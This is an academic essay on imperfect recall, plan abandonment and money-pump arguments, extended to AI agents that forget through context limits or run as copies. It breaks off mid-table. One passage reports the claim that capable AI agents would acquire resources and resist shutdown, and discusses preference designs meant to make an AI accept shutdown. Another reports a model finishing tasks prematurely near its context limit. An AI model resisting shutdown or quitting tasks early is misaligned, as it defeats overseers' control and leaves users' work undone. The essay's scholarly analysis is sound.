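One argument for satisfying independence is that the cautious gambler will otherwise be unable to carry out her own plans. Suppose she first faces a 1/3 chance of getting nothing. If she survives that, she can choose between $1 million for certain and a fair coin toss for $3 million. At the outset, planning to toss the coin gives her a 1/3 chance of $3 million, and planning to take the certain money gives her a 2/3 chance of $1 million. She prefers the first plan, so she adopts it. But once she has survived the initial risk, she prefers the certain $1 million to the coin toss, and takes it.

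Hammond (1988), in *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility*, turned this kind of example into a theorem. It concerns a rule that picks out the acceptable options at every choice in every decision tree. He makes the following assumptions:

1. **Only consequences matter.** If two trees make the same consequences achievable, acceptable behaviour must lead to the same consequences in both. Anything the agent cares about, including regret, counts as part of the consequences.
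2. **The past does not matter.** At any choice, the agent must act as it would if the part of the tree still ahead were the whole problem.
3. **The rule covers every finite tree.**
4. **Small changes in probability do not cause sudden changes in what is acceptable.**

The gambler's case shows how independence follows from these assumptions. By assumption 2, she must choose the certain $1 million after surviving the initial risk, because that is what she would choose if she faced only that decision. By assumption 1, she must then prefer a 2/3 chance of $1 million to a 1/3 chance of $3 million when she chooses between them directly, because the tree offers exactly these two lotteries. Assumption 3 lets us build a similar tree for any two lotteries and any initial risk, so independence holds in general. If assumption 4 also holds, the agent must maximise expected utility. Hammond later derives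 independence from a condition he calls "prerationality", which is meant to exclude plans with predictably regrettable consequences.

Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, rejects assumption 2, separability. (Machina calls it "consequentialism", a word Hammond uses for assumption 1.) As Gul and Lantto report his view, an agent that breaks independence still treats a risk as relevant after it has passed. The gambler ran a 1/3 risk of getting nothing, and this still affects how she values what is left. Although she breaks independence, she tosses the coin as planned because she evaluates the whole lottery as it looked at the outset.

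Machina describes a mother with one indivisible treat and two children. She would rather toss a coin than simply give the treat to either child. If she considered only the future, she would want to toss again after her daughter won. Instead she gives her daughter the treat, because her son has already had his chance. Gul and Lantto think that examples like this depend on fairness and are less relevant to rational choice under risk. Hammond can also count a fair procedure among the consequences, so that giving the treat to the daughter after a toss differs from simply giving it to her.

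Gul and Lantto accept Machina's objection to assumption 2 but ask whether something weaker would be reasonable. Suppose an agent has two optimal plans: drive to work if it rains and cycle if it is sunny, or take the bus if it rains and walk if it is sunny. Under one of their proposals, it should also be optimal to drive if it rains and walk if it is sunny. They prove that an agent whose choices fit a continuous ranking of lotteries, and who always prefers better odds of better prizes, meets this condition exactly when the ranking satisfies betweenness.

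A forgetful agent can maximise expected utility and still fail the condition. Halpern and Pass's symmetric version of the stop-or-continue problem has two optimal plans, each worth 2.5. One stops only in state 1, and the other stops only in state 2. If we combine the first plan's instruction for state 1 with the second plan's instruction for state 2, the agent stops in both states and gets only 2.

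In Gul and Lantto's trees, the agent knows exactly where it is at every choice, so their theorem does not cover this forgetful agent. Anyone who applied the theorem here would wrongly conclude that the agent violated betweenness, and therefore independence.

### When does a change of plan reveal a broken axiom?

An agent can want to abandon an optimal plan without having preferences that violate an axiom, and can have such preferences without wanting to abandon an optimal plan. The dynamic argument, however, treats the wish to abandon the plan as a sign of the violation.

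| Agent | Satisfies the axioms? | Wants to abandon its best plan? |
|---|---|---|
| Expected-utility maximiser with perfect recall | Yes | No |
| Cautious gambler who considers only what is still ahead | No | Yes |
| Cautious gambler who follows Machina | No | No |
| Absent-minded driver who can reset his rule at an exit | Yes | Yes |

If an agent has perfect recall, fixed preferences and standard beliefs, and considers only what is still ahead, then it violates independence or another axiom if it wants to abandon an optimal plan. This inference fails without perfect recall, as the absent-minded driver example shows. The failure doesn't require absent-mindedness, since the agent in the stop-or-continue problem also wants to abandon its best plan when it sees state 1.

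Hammond's second assumption, which treats the part of the tree still ahead as a separate problem, fails in these cases. In the stop-or-continue problem, the part after state 1 includes a final choice at which the agent has forgotten the state. If we detach that part, state 1 is the only state left, so the agent knows which state it is in when it makes that choice. It would continue and pick *l* for a payoff of 3, but only because detaching the branch gave it information it would have forgotten in the full tree.

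The driver faces a similar difficulty. If we detach the part of the tree that starts at the second exit, he should exit. If he has no coin, the best plan for the whole tree is to continue. Hammond's assumption requires him to do both, but he has to follow one rule at both exits because he cannot tell them apart.

Hammond's argument can survive this objection. He needs only one suitable tree for each pair of lotteries, and he can choose trees in which the agent forgets nothing. As long as the agent ranks lotteries the same way whether or not it will forget something, the argument also supports independence for forgetful agents. But an observer who sees an agent abandon a plan cannot infer that it has broken an axiom without first checking its memory.

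The inference also depends on where the agent believes it is and what it thinks it controls. A driver who thinks he controls only his present action follows the best plan if he has thirding beliefs but departs from it if he has halving beliefs, even though his preferences are the same. A simpler test, which does not depend on memory, is to offer the agent a single choice between lotteries with known probabilities, and the driver passes this test while the gambler fails.

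### Changing beliefs over time

A similar argument applies to beliefs. Bayesians hold that an agent should update by conditionalisation, which means that if it learns *E* and nothing else, its new probability for any claim *H* should equal its old probability for *H* given *E*. David Lewis devised a Dutch book against agents that plan to update in any other way, and Paul Teller published it in 1973.

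For example, suppose someone thinks there is an even chance that tomorrow's forecast will predict rain. If it does, she now thinks rain would be 60% likely, but she plans to give it only 50% when she hears the forecast. A bookmaker who knows her plan can offer her the following bets:

| | Forecast of rain, then rain | Forecast of rain, then dry | No forecast of rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today: she pays 60 for a ticket worth 100 if it rains, with a refund if the forecast does not predict rain | +40 | −60 | 0 |
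| Today: an even bet of 5 that the forecast will predict rain | +5 | +5 | −5 |
| After a forecast of rain: she sells a ticket worth 100 if it rains, for 50 | −50 | +50 | No bet |
| Total | −5 | −5 | −5 |

She regards each bet as fair when she makes it, but she always loses 5. If she planned to give rain more than 60%, the bookmaker could reverse the bets.

An agent that always conditionalises can never forget anything it is certain of, because if *E* has probability 1, it still has probability 1 given anything the agent might learn. Anyone who forgets such a thing therefore breaks the rule, though it would be harsh to call this irrational.

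William Talbott raised this problem in 1991 with the example of a man who has spaghetti for dinner. That evening, he is certain of what he ate. A year later he has forgotten, so he relies on how often he has spaghetti. If that is one evening in ten, he gives a probability of 1/10 to having had spaghetti that evening, which seems right.

To exploit the man's forgetting, a bookmaker has to keep the bets from revealing what he ate. Suppose that on the night of the dinner, the bookmaker sells him a ticket for 99 that pays 100 if he ate spaghetti. If the bookmaker buys it back for 10 a year later, the man loses 89. But if the man finds that he once paid 99 for the ticket, he can work out what he ate. The bookmaker therefore has to make sure that he forgets the purchase too, and then offer to buy a new ticket on the same dinner from him for 10. If the bookmaker makes this offer only to past customers,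 and the man knows this, he can work out what he ate from the offer itself.

Suppose instead that the bookmaker makes both offers whatever the man had for dinner. On nine evenings out of ten, the man refuses the first ticket, and a year later he receives 10 for a ticket that never pays out. Before dinner, his expected gain from the whole arrangement is

1/10 × (−89) + 9/10 × 10 = 0.1.

The bookmaker can guarantee a profit only by using a record that the man lacks. Gustafsson requires the victim of a money pump to know in advance everything the exploiter knows about the offers, because losing to someone better informed "need not be a sign of irrationality". The same standard seems appropriate here. The woman who misuses the forecast loses to a bookmaker who knows nothing that she doesn't, but the man who forgets his dinner loses to one who is better informed.

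### Trusting a later self

In 1984, Bas van Fraassen proposed a related principle called reflection. Your current probability for a claim, given that you will later give it probability *r*, should be *r*. This makes sense if you are certain that you will conditionalise on whatever you learn, because your later self will then know everything you know now and perhaps more. For example, if the forecast will leave you with a probability for rain of either 60% or 20%, and the two are equally likely, you should now give rain a probability of 40%.

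But a later self that has forgotten something is no expert. Talbott's diner may know that in a year he will give a probability of 1/10 to his having eaten spaghetti tonight. Reflection then requires him to give it 1/10 now, while the plate is still in front of him. Van Fraassen defended Reflection with a Dutch book argument. He also compared a person's commitment to her own judgement to a promise, which she would undermine by adding that she probably won't keep it. The comparison is less persuasive for memory, because you cannot keep a promise never to forget.

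In David Christensen's 1991 example, a drug distorts a person's beliefs rather than making her forget. She has taken LSQ, which will soon make her confident that she can fly. She should not become confident now just because she expects to be confident later. Christensen also questioned whether the Dutch book reveals irrationality. Suppose a wife thinks rain is 60% likely and her husband thinks it is 50% likely. A bookmaker can sell her a ticket for 60 that pays 100 if it rains, and buy an identical one from him for 50. The couple then loses 10 whatever the weather, though neither of them has to be irrational. One person's beliefs can differ in the same way a year apart if her evidence has changed.

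This comparison does not excuse every change of mind. The diner's two opinions differ because he has lost evidence, but the woman who hears the forecast still remembers everything she knew the day before. Her new evidence does not explain why she departs from her earlier judgement about what it would show.

Frank Arntzenius showed in 2003 that a person may have to break conditionalisation even if she never forgets anything. A traveller sets out for Shangri-La, and its guardians toss a fair coin to choose her route. If it lands heads, she goes through the mountains. If it lands tails, she goes by the sea, but when she arrives, the guardians replace her memory of the sea with a false memory of the mountains. She knows all this in advance. The coin lands heads, and on the mountain road she is certain of it. When she arrives, she still remembers the mountains, but she would have the same memory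 if the coin had landed tails, so it seems her probability for heads should fall from 1 to ½.

One response to such cases is that forgetting is a misfortune rather than a failure of rationality. On this view, a rational person responds correctly to the evidence she has, and the diner does this on both occasions. A stricter view is that people should change their beliefs only in response to evidence, so the diner falls short when he loses his certainty. This may be a reasonable ideal for memory, since remembering is better than forgetting. But it is not useful advice to the traveller, who cannot tell from memory whether she was certain of heads or tails on the road.

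### Beliefs for an agent that cannot follow the ideal rule

Isaacs and Russell (2022), in *Updating Without Evidence*, ask what an agent should plan to believe when it cannot reliably follow its plans. Schwarz, in *Isaacs and Russell on updating without evidence*, explains that the standard picture of updating assumes an agent is perfectly sensitive to its evidence, meaning that it updates on *E* if and only if *E* is true. Isaacs and Russell drop this assumption. They evaluate a plan by the expected accuracy of the agent's beliefs if it tries to follow the plan, including cases where it fails. Their examples are about unreliable perception and self-control, not forgetting, but the method also suits an agent that expects to forget.

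In one example, a woman is waiting in a café for an old friend. The next person to come in is equally likely to be the friend or a similar-looking stranger. If it is the friend, she always recognises him. If it is a stranger, half the time she responds as she had planned to respond to her friend. She might plan to be certain that it is her friend when she sees him, and to keep her credence in this at ½ when she sees a stranger. But she would then be certain that a stranger was her friend in a quarter of all cases.

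One common measure of inaccuracy is the squared distance between the agent's probability and the truth, where the truth counts as 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Suppose she plans to give probability *x* to "this is my friend" when it is, and *y* when it is a stranger. Her expected inaccuracy is

½(1 − *x*)² + ¼*x*² + ¼*y*².

This is lowest, at 1/6, when *x* = 2/3 and *y* = 0. Under her original plan, it is 5/16. Isaacs and Russell point out that the best plan is not a form of conditionalisation, since she goes from 1/2 to 2/3 on seeing her friend without becoming certain of anything new.

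The same method applies to the traveller. In Shangri-La she remembers the mountains whichever road she took, so any plan leaves her with the same probability *x* for heads in both cases. Her expected inaccuracy is ½(1 − *x*)² + ½*x*², which has its minimum of ¼ at *x* = ½. If she planned to remain certain of heads whenever she remembered the mountains, it would be ½. Her best plan is therefore to give up her certainty, even though doing so makes her belief less accurate on the road she took.

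Some philosophers would replace conditionalisation with a rule that gives this answer directly. The agent keeps a fixed set of starting probabilities, called "ur-priors", and always conditionalises them on all the evidence it currently has. This gives the same results as ordinary conditionalisation unless the agent loses evidence, in which case the rule discards whatever depended on that evidence, so the diner returns to 1/10 and the traveller to ½. Meacham, in *Ur-Priors, Conditionalization, and Ur-Prior Conditionalization*, lists evidence loss among the reasons people have turned to such rules, but notes that authors understand the rule differently and that their versions solve different problems.

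One difficulty is that people often keep a belief after forgetting their evidence for it. A woman may be sure that her passport is valid without remembering when she checked. If only her remembered evidence counted, she would have to abandon this belief and many others like it. She can keep the belief by treating her confidence as evidence, if she is usually this confident only when she has checked. The traveller cannot do the same, because she would remember the mountains just as confidently if she had come by the sea.

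## Do money-pump arguments need an agent that remembers?

Money-pump arguments try to show what goes wrong for an agent that breaks one of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, which their theorem does not show. They describe a series of offers that would lead the agent to pay for something it could have kept for free. Since the offers come one after another, it may matter whether the agent remembers the earlier ones and takes them into account.

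### A claim about advanced AI

Writers on AI safety have used these arguments to predict how powerful AI systems will behave. Eliezer Yudkowsky sets out the case in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). In one of his examples, Alice starts with 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades the 8 apples for 2 oranges, then one orange for 2 apples, then another orange for 3 apples. She ends up with 5 apples and 1 orange, so she would have done better not to trade. The first trade makes sense only if an orange is worth at least 4 apples to her, and the second only if it is worth at most 2.

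Alice's strategy is "dominated", because another one would have left her better off by her own standards. Yudkowsky holds that a large family of "coherence theorems" generalises the example by showing that we can view any agent that avoids dominated strategies as having consistent probabilities and utilities. He grants that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation to achieve. But if an AI is far more capable than we are, we may be unable to spot its remaining mistakes, and it will look coherent to us.

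The argument's premises are that any agent we cannot view as maximising expected utility is liable to choose dominated strategies, and that sufficiently capable agents will not choose such strategies. The conclusion is that we will be able to view sufficiently capable agents as maximising expected utility. People who make this argument often add that such agents are likely to acquire resources and resist being shut down.

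The philosopher Elliott Thornley objects that no theorem establishes the first premise. Dominated strategies do not appear in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem or in Savage's. Dutch book arguments involve sure losses, but they constrain an agent's beliefs, not its preferences. The complete class theorem comes closest. It shows that a policy for responding to observations avoids domination exactly when it maximises expected utility under some probability distribution that rules nothing out. However, it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

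One critic replied that every theorem has assumptions, and offered a simple coherence theorem as an example. Suppose a fixed function gives the price an agent would pay to move from any situation to any other. If no trader can profit from a series of trades that returns the agent to its starting situation, the agent's preferences contain no cycle of three. Thornley accepts the theorem but points out that an agent without cyclic preferences need not maximise expected utility.

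The theorem's assumptions are also relevant to memory. A function that sets a price for every move requires that the agent can compare all its options. And if the price depends only on the agent's present situation and the one on offer, it cannot vary with what the agent did before.

### A pump for options the agent cannot compare

The main dispute is about completeness. Thornley gives the example of an agent that has no preference between a Fabergé egg and its long-lost wedding album. If the agent were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make it prefer the egg. If it still has no preference after the dollar is added, it has a "preferential gap" between the two, and its preferences are incomplete.

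Call the egg A, the egg minus a dollar A−, and the album B. The agent prefers A to A− and has a preferential gap between B and each of them. It starts with A and knows that it will get these offers:

1. It can swap A for B.
2. If it does, it can then swap B for A−.

Neither swap goes against its preferences, but if it makes both, it has paid a dollar for an egg it already had. The philosopher Ruth Chang suggested this money pump in 1997, and *Money-Pump Arguments* examines it in detail.

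The agent can also refuse either swap without going against its preferences. Thornley therefore proposes a rule that the agent should never choose anything worse than an option it has already turned down. If the agent has given up A, it then has to keep B, because A− is worse than A.

Thornley shows that this rule never requires the agent to act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which offers are coming, and it plans ahead. Suppose the agent has turned down A and must now choose between Y and Z, and it prefers Y. The rule conflicts with this preference only if Y is worse than A. In that case Z is also worse than A, because Z is worse than Y. Turning down A could only have led to something worse, so an agent that plans ahead would have taken A.

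*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* supports a similar conclusion with theorems. It responds to John Wentworth and David Lorell, who argued that preferential gaps lead agents to play strictly dominated strategies. The dispute matters in practice because Thornley wants to use such gaps to design an AI that willingly shuts down when someone presses a button.

### What the agent has to remember

Thornley's rule refers to past options, so it seems to require memory, but the agent needs only a list of the options it has turned down, not its full history. In the problem with the egg and the album, it doesn't even need the list. It gets the offer of A− only after giving up A, so if it knows the order of the offers, it can infer from the second offer that it once had A. It can then follow the plan "swap once, then keep B" even if it has forgotten the first swap.

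Now suppose a coin toss determines how the problem starts. If it lands heads, the agent starts with A and gets the same two offers as before. If it lands tails, the agent starts with B, never has a chance to get A, and can swap B for A−. When the offer of A− comes, the agent has forgotten how the coin landed and whether it ever had A. The two situations form one information set, so the agent must respond the same way in both.

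| Response to the offer of B (heads only) | Response to the offer of A− | Result after heads | Result after tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep A | Keep B | A | B |
| Keep A | Take A− | A | A− |
| Take B | Keep B | B | B |
| Take B | Take A− | A− | A− |
| Take B | Keep B after heads, take A− after tails | B | A− |

The plan to make every swap is dominated. If the agent kept A but still took A− after tails, it would do better after heads and equally well after tails. The plan in the last row obeys Thornley's rule, because after tails the agent has not turned down anything better than A−. But the agent can follow this plan only if it remembers whether it had A.

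The forgetful agent can avoid the dominated plan either by never giving up A or by always keeping B. If it has also forgotten its plan by the time it is offered A−, it can't be sure that it would have kept A. Keeping B is then the cautious choice, since it is safe whatever the agent did earlier.

### Does caution complete the agent's preferences?

An agent that always keeps B when it could have A− behaves as if it preferred B to A−. Each of the forgetful agent's three undominated plans is consistent with some complete ranking of the options. For example, an agent that ranks B first, then A, then A− would take B and keep it.

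No complete ranking is consistent with the plan that requires memory. Under such a ranking, taking B after heads would mean that B is at least as good as A, and taking A− after tails would mean that A− is at least as good as B. A− would then be at least as good as A, which is false. So in this problem, forgetting rules out the only undominated plan that would reveal the preferential gap.

The forgetful agent keeps B because it doesn't know how the coin landed, not because it now prefers B to A−. If it learned that the coin had landed tails, it could take A− without breaking Thornley's rule, whereas an agent that preferred B would still keep B. But if it never finds out, its choices in this problem will look the same as those of an agent with complete preferences.

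Other problems can reveal the difference, even if the agent remembers nothing. Suppose the agent follows a simpler rule: it keeps what it has unless it can swap it for something it strictly prefers. It then needs to know only what it has now. Every swap is an improvement, so it never ends up with something worse than it had before. It also never ends up with something worse than an option it refused. If it did, that option would have been better than what it had at the time, and it would have accepted.

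If an agent following this rule starts with A, it won't swap A for B. If it starts with B, it won't swap B even for A plus a dollar. No complete ranking fits both choices, because A would have to be at least as good as A plus a dollar. Incomplete preferences can therefore be safe from exploitation with almost no memory. But the agent can miss out on gains. If it could swap A for B and then B for A plus a dollar, it would refuse the first swap and never get the extra dollar.

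### Do money pumps assume that the agent has no memory?

Some readers of *Money-Pump Arguments* complain that its agents seem to have no memory. Even an agent with cyclic preferences could keep track of its trades and refuse any that would complete a money pump, so these readers ask why it should choose as if the earlier offers had never happened.

Gustafsson's answer in *Money-Pump Arguments* is separability, the assumption, shared with Hammond, that only what the agent can still reach is relevant to its choice. This limits which facts matter to the choice, not which facts the agent knows. His agents know the whole series of offers in advance and always know which offer they are facing. They set the past aside because they regard it as a sunk cost. Once the agent has given up the egg, nothing it does can bring back the chance to keep it for free.

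Others defend the memoryless agent as a deliberate simplification. They say the money pump shows why we need a consistent ranking to describe a system as trying to bring about particular outcomes. Critics reply that an agent can avoid money pumps by refusing a few trades, and that it may lose more by changing its preferences to satisfy an axiom, because it would have to give up something it cares about.

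### Can foresight protect cyclic preferences?

Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, examine an agent that prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. In the standard money pump, the agent starts with A and can swap A for C, then C for B, then B for A−. If it considers each offer in isolation, it accepts all three and ends up paying to get back the A it started with.

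If the agent plans ahead by backward induction, it avoids this. It predicts that it would swap B for A−, so accepting B would leave it with A−. It prefers C to A−, so it stops after the first swap and keeps C without paying anything.

Gustafsson and Rabinowicz then change the order of the offers. In their "Upfront Money Pump", the agent starts with A and gets up to three offers. Accepting any of them ends the series. The table lists the last offer first because the agent reasons backwards.

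| Offer | What it gets if it accepts | What it expects if it refuses | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third | C | A | Accept |
| Second | B | C | Accept |
| First | A− | B | Accept |

The agent accepts the first offer and pays for A, which it could have kept for free by refusing all three offers. A better memory would not help, because the agent pays at the first offer, when there are no earlier offers to remember. To keep A for free, it would have to refuse C at the third offer, even though it prefers C to A.

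Under Thornley's rule, the agent would refuse C because C is worse than B, which it has already turned down. But this time the rule conflicts with the agent's preferences, since they are not transitive. An agent with incomplete preferences can use its memory to avoid exploitation without ever acting against those preferences, whereas one with cyclic preferences must also be willing to choose something it likes less.

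The new order of offers also addresses a common objection to backward induction. The method usually assumes that the agent would still choose rationally, and expect to do so, after making an irrational choice. In the Upfront Money Pump, we only need to assume this at points that the agent can reach by choosing rationally:

1. Suppose it were rational to refuse both of the first two offers. The agent would then accept C at the third. But it prefers B to C, so it should not have refused B.
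2. Suppose it were rational to refuse just the first offer. The agent would then accept B at the second. But it prefers A− to B, so it should not have refused A−.

Refusing the first offer is therefore irrational for an agent with these preferences.

### A longer pump for incomplete preferences

In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson accepts that the agent's preferences in the problem with the egg and the album do not force it to lose a dollar, but argues that giving up the egg (A) is irrational. Making both swaps is irrational, so at least one of them must be. Swapping B for A− is not irrational, because the agent has no preference between them and, by separability, the lost chance to keep A is irrelevant. The mistake must therefore be giving up A. Gustafsson adds that whether a choice is rational now cannot depend on what the agent will do later, so giving up A is irrational even if the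 agent goes on to keep B.

This leads him to a principle of precaution, under which an agent should not give up something for a later choice that could leave it with a worse version of that thing and cannot give it anything it prefers. An agent that follows this principle keeps the egg and avoids the two-offer pump, but Gustafsson shows that the agent is still vulnerable to a longer pump.

Let A−− be the egg minus two dollars and B− the album minus a dollar. Suppose these differences are too small to close the gap between the egg and the album. The agent starts with A and gets up to four offers, and accepting any of them ends the series.

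| Offer | What it gets if it accepts | What it might get if it refuses | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth | B− | A | Either |
| Third | B | A or B− | Accept, as a precaution |
| Second | A−− | B | Either |
| First | A− | A−− or B | Accept, as a precaution |

The agent pays a dollar at the first offer, although it could have kept A for free by refusing every offer.

Thornley's rule also blocks this pump. An agent that has refused A− will not take A−−, and one that has refused B will not take B−. It can therefore keep A without risk from the later offers. As in the shorter problem, it doesn't need to remember what it refused, because it reaches each offer only by refusing all the earlier ones.

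### The case against sticking to a plan

Thornley's rule resembles resolute choice, in which an agent carries out a plan because it adopted that plan earlier. *Money-Pump Arguments* distinguishes six ways to be resolute and rejects all of them as defences against money-pump arguments.

| How the agent sticks to its plan | Gustafsson's objection |
|---|---|
| It acts against its present preferences | Its preferences already include everything it cares about, so this is irrational |
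| It changes its preferences to fit the plan | If it has to change its preferences to avoid exploitation, the original ones still seem irrational |
| It loses the ability to deviate | Adopting a plan does not take away the ability to abandon it |
| It has a higher-level preference for being steadfast | This should already be part of its overall preferences |
| It cares whether it sticks to the plan | Having adopted a plan is not in itself a reason to follow it |
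| It follows the plan unless it prefers not to | If it doesn't prefer the plan, there is nothing irrational about deviating |

Some of these methods would work for an agent that forgets its plan. An agent that had changed its preferences or blocked its alternatives would do as planned even if it didn't remember why. Gustafsson objects that the original decision tree did not include these options. If we add them to the tree, we can also attach a penalty large enough that the agent would rather not use them.

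The method in the last row is the closest to Thornley's rule. Gustafsson acknowledges that the method would block his four-offer pump if rationality required agents to follow it, but he sees no reason why rationality would require this. Suppose the agent planned to keep A and has reached the fourth offer. Its only reason for not planning to take B− was presumably that it could have had B instead. Now that B is gone, this reason no longer applies.

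But Gustafsson also says that following a plan in this way does not violate separability, as long as nobody claims it is required. This matters for the argument about AI because Gustafsson wants to show that incomplete preferences are irrational, whereas Yudkowsky needs to show that capable agents will not have them. An agent that sticks to its plans out of habit avoids the loss, even if deviating would have been equally rational. Gustafsson's argument therefore gives little reason to expect capable agents to have complete preferences.

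### A pump that works only if the agent remembers

Elga and Gustafsson (2026), in *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking*, consider agents that prefer known odds to unknown ones. Suppose there are two urns of red and black balls, and someone will draw a ball from each. Half the balls in the first urn are red, but the agent has no idea how many are red in the second. It would rather bet on red from the first urn than on red from the second, and likewise for black.

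Elga and Gustafsson show that one of these preferences must disappear or reverse if the agent learns whether the two balls have the same colour. If they do, bets on the same colour from either urn pay out in the same cases, so the agent no longer prefers the known urn. If the colours differ, there are two possibilities:

- **The agent no longer prefers red from the known urn to red from the unknown urn.** Its original preference about red then disappears or reverses whatever it learns.
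- **The agent still prefers red from the known urn.** Since the colours differ, this bet now pays out in the same cases as black from the unknown urn. Similarly, red from the unknown urn pays out in the same cases as black from the known urn. So the agent now prefers black from the unknown urn to black from the known urn, and its original preference about black disappears or reverses whatever it learns.

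An exploiter can use this. Suppose the preference about red is the one that changes, and the agent starts with a ticket on red from the known urn. The ticket carries a one-cent charge. The agent can pay another cent to end the problem there. Otherwise, it will learn whether the colours match and can then swap its ticket for one on red from the unknown urn, with no charge.

Once it has this information, it will like the unknown urn at least as much as the known one, so it will swap to avoid the one-cent charge. It can predict this at the start, when it would still rather pay two cents than bet on the unknown urn. So it pays the extra cent, even though it could have kept its original ticket by refusing both offers.

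Earlier arguments of this kind often relied on a strong form of backward induction, which assumes that the agent expects to choose rationally even after an irrational choice. Elga and Gustafsson do not need this assumption, because paying the extra cent ends the problem. They do assume that the agent has complete and transitive preferences, and that it ignores what its bets would have paid in possibilities it has ruled out.

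This pump works only if the agent remembers what it learns. Suppose that, before it can swap its ticket, it forgets whether the colours matched. It will then prefer the known urn again and refuse to swap. If it can predict this, it has no reason to pay the extra cent at the start. So two agents can have the same attitude to ambiguity, yet only the one with the better memory loses money.

### Forgetting the past or ignoring it

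An agent that has forgotten its earlier options can behave just like one that remembers them but considers them irrelevant. Either might swap the album for A− after giving up the egg. We could tell them apart by giving each agent a record of its earlier offers. The record wouldn't affect the agent that considers the past irrelevant, but the one that had forgotten might now keep the album.

The same test helps identify the cause of a loss. An agent with cyclic preferences still pays in the Upfront Money Pump even with a perfect record of every offer. An agent with incomplete preferences can use the record to avoid losing, unless it accepts separability and ignores what the record shows.

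Forgetting can also cost an agent money even when there is nothing wrong with its preferences. Suppose a museum pass is worth $10 to a visitor and costs $4, and a second pass is worthless to her. She knows that a seller will approach her twice, but each time she won't know whether he has approached her before. The museum's front desk holds any pass she buys, so she can't check whether she already has one. She cares only about her expected gain in dollars.

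If she buys with probability *p* each time, her expected gain is

10(1 − (1 − *p*)²) − 8*p* = 12*p* − 10*p*².

| Plan | Expected gain |
|---|---|
| Buy exactly once (requires memory) | $6.00 |
| Buy with probability 0.6 each time | $3.60 |
| Always buy | $2.00 |
| Never buy | $0.00 |

Her best plan without memory is to buy with probability 0.6 at each offer, so she ends up with a useless second pass 36% of the time. If she cannot randomise, she should always buy, and she is certain to waste $4. The seller makes both offers whatever she does, so he doesn't exploit any information that she lacked when she made her plan. If she kept a receipt, she would buy only one pass, even though her preferences would be the same.

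Gustafsson's principle against exploitation does not imply that she is irrational, because it compares only plans that an agent can intentionally follow, and she cannot intentionally follow the plan to buy exactly once. She could refuse both offers, but then she would have no pass.

Refusing every offer requires no memory, so a forgetful agent that knows which offers to expect can always plan to keep what it started with. If it still pays and gets nothing in return, the cause is something other than forgetting, but it may not be the agent's preferences. For example, when Sleeping Beauty combines halving beliefs with causal decision theory (CDT), she accepts bets that lose money overall, even though all she wants is more money.

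## What does consistency require of AI agents that forget or run in copies?

Unlike the museum visitor, an AI agent usually has a developer who can decide what records it keeps, so its imperfect recall is partly a design choice. *Imperfect-Recall Games* argues that forgetful AI agents are easier to model than forgetful people because forgetting by design follows predictable rules.

### How current agents keep and lose information

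Most current AI agents consist of a language model and the software around it. The software sends the model a text, carries out the actions the model requests, such as opening a file, adds the results to the text and calls the model again. The model itself retains nothing about the task between calls, so everything it can use has to be in the text it receives, which must fit into its "context window".

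*Context engineering* (Isabella He, 2026), a guide from the AI company Anthropic, shows how quickly the context window can fill up. An agent had to compare eight review documents on ageing research. By its fifth call, the text contained about 335,000 tokens (words or parts of words), 96% of them from the documents. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 has room for a million tokens, but an earlier model with room for 200,000 would have had to stop after the third call. Models also recall details less reliably as the text gets longer, so an agent may in effect forget something that is still in its window.

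The guide describes three remedies. Compaction replaces the whole conversation with a summary and is "lossy by design". Tool-result clearing deletes old results, such as the contents of a file, but keeps the record that the agent opened the file. With a memory tool, the agent writes notes to files outside the context window and can read them later, even in a new session.

OpenAI also offers compaction and encrypts the compacted record, so a developer cannot read it to check what the agent still knows. *Compaction*, part of the documentation for the UK AI Security Institute's model-testing software, lists several strategies, including the companies' own methods and summaries written by a model. The same model may therefore forget different things in a test and in ordinary use.

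Long projects also run over several sessions, and VentureBeat quotes Anthropic as saying that "each new session begins with no memory of what came before". Developers can split a task among several instances of a model. *Anthropic Context Engineering*, a third-party summary of the company's advice, describes sub-agents that each start with an empty context window, may use tens of thousands of tokens, and return only a condensed result.

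### Which of these agents are absent-minded?

A fixed model's output probabilities depend only on its input. Two calls with identical input therefore belong to the same information set, whatever happened before them. If the model samples its output, it makes a fresh draw at each call, so it follows a behavioural strategy.

| Situation | What the agent cannot tell | Type |
|---|---|---|
| A summary omits a fact but shows how far the task has got | A fact it once knew | Forgetting |
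| The software clears a file's contents but keeps the record of opening it | What it saw, though not what it did | Forgetting |
| A new session starts from the same prompt, with no notes | Whether it has already done this | Absent-mindedness |
| Sub-agents work on different assignments without communicating | What the others have seen and done | Team |
| Copies receive identical inputs | Which copy it is, and whether another has acted | Team that is absent-minded if we treat it as one agent |

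An agent whose tool results are cleared remembers what it did but may forget what it observed, which is roughly the opposite of occurrence memory. This makes planning harder because it can violate A-loss recall, which lets an agent forget an observation that distinguishes two paths only if it has also forgotten an action that differed between them. An agent that opens a file takes the same action whatever the file contains, so it has no such action to forget. Clearing can therefore create the same difficulty as the stop-or-continue problem, in which the agent forgets the state before its final choice. However, an AI agent can usually open the file again.

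An agent that expects to forget may also behave differently beforehand. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish tasks too early as it approached its context limit. Anthropic responded by adding context resets to the surrounding software. Stopping early can be the right choice for an agent that is about to forget. In the forgetful coin problem, the best plan is to stop after heads because the agent will not remember the result when it has to answer. Whether an AI agent should stop depends on what its summary will preserve.

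### Three calls with the same input

Tewolde and colleagues' example with three exits could describe an AI agent whose software calls it up to three times with identical input. The agent gets 10 if it continues twice and then exits, 1 if it continues three times, and 0 otherwise. If it continues with probability *c* at each call, its expected payoff is 10*c*² − 9*c*³. The maximum is about 1.83, at *c* = 20/27, compared with 1 for always continuing. At that probability, the agent gets 0 in 45% of runs, 1 in 41% and 10 in 14%.

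Turning off random sampling to make this agent more predictable would therefore lower the best payoff it could achieve. The agent could avoid this loss if each input contained a random request number. It could exit whenever the number fell within a fixed 26% of the range, which would have the same effect as sampling.

Notes would help much more:

| What the agent's input records | Best rule | Expected payoff |
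|---|---|---|
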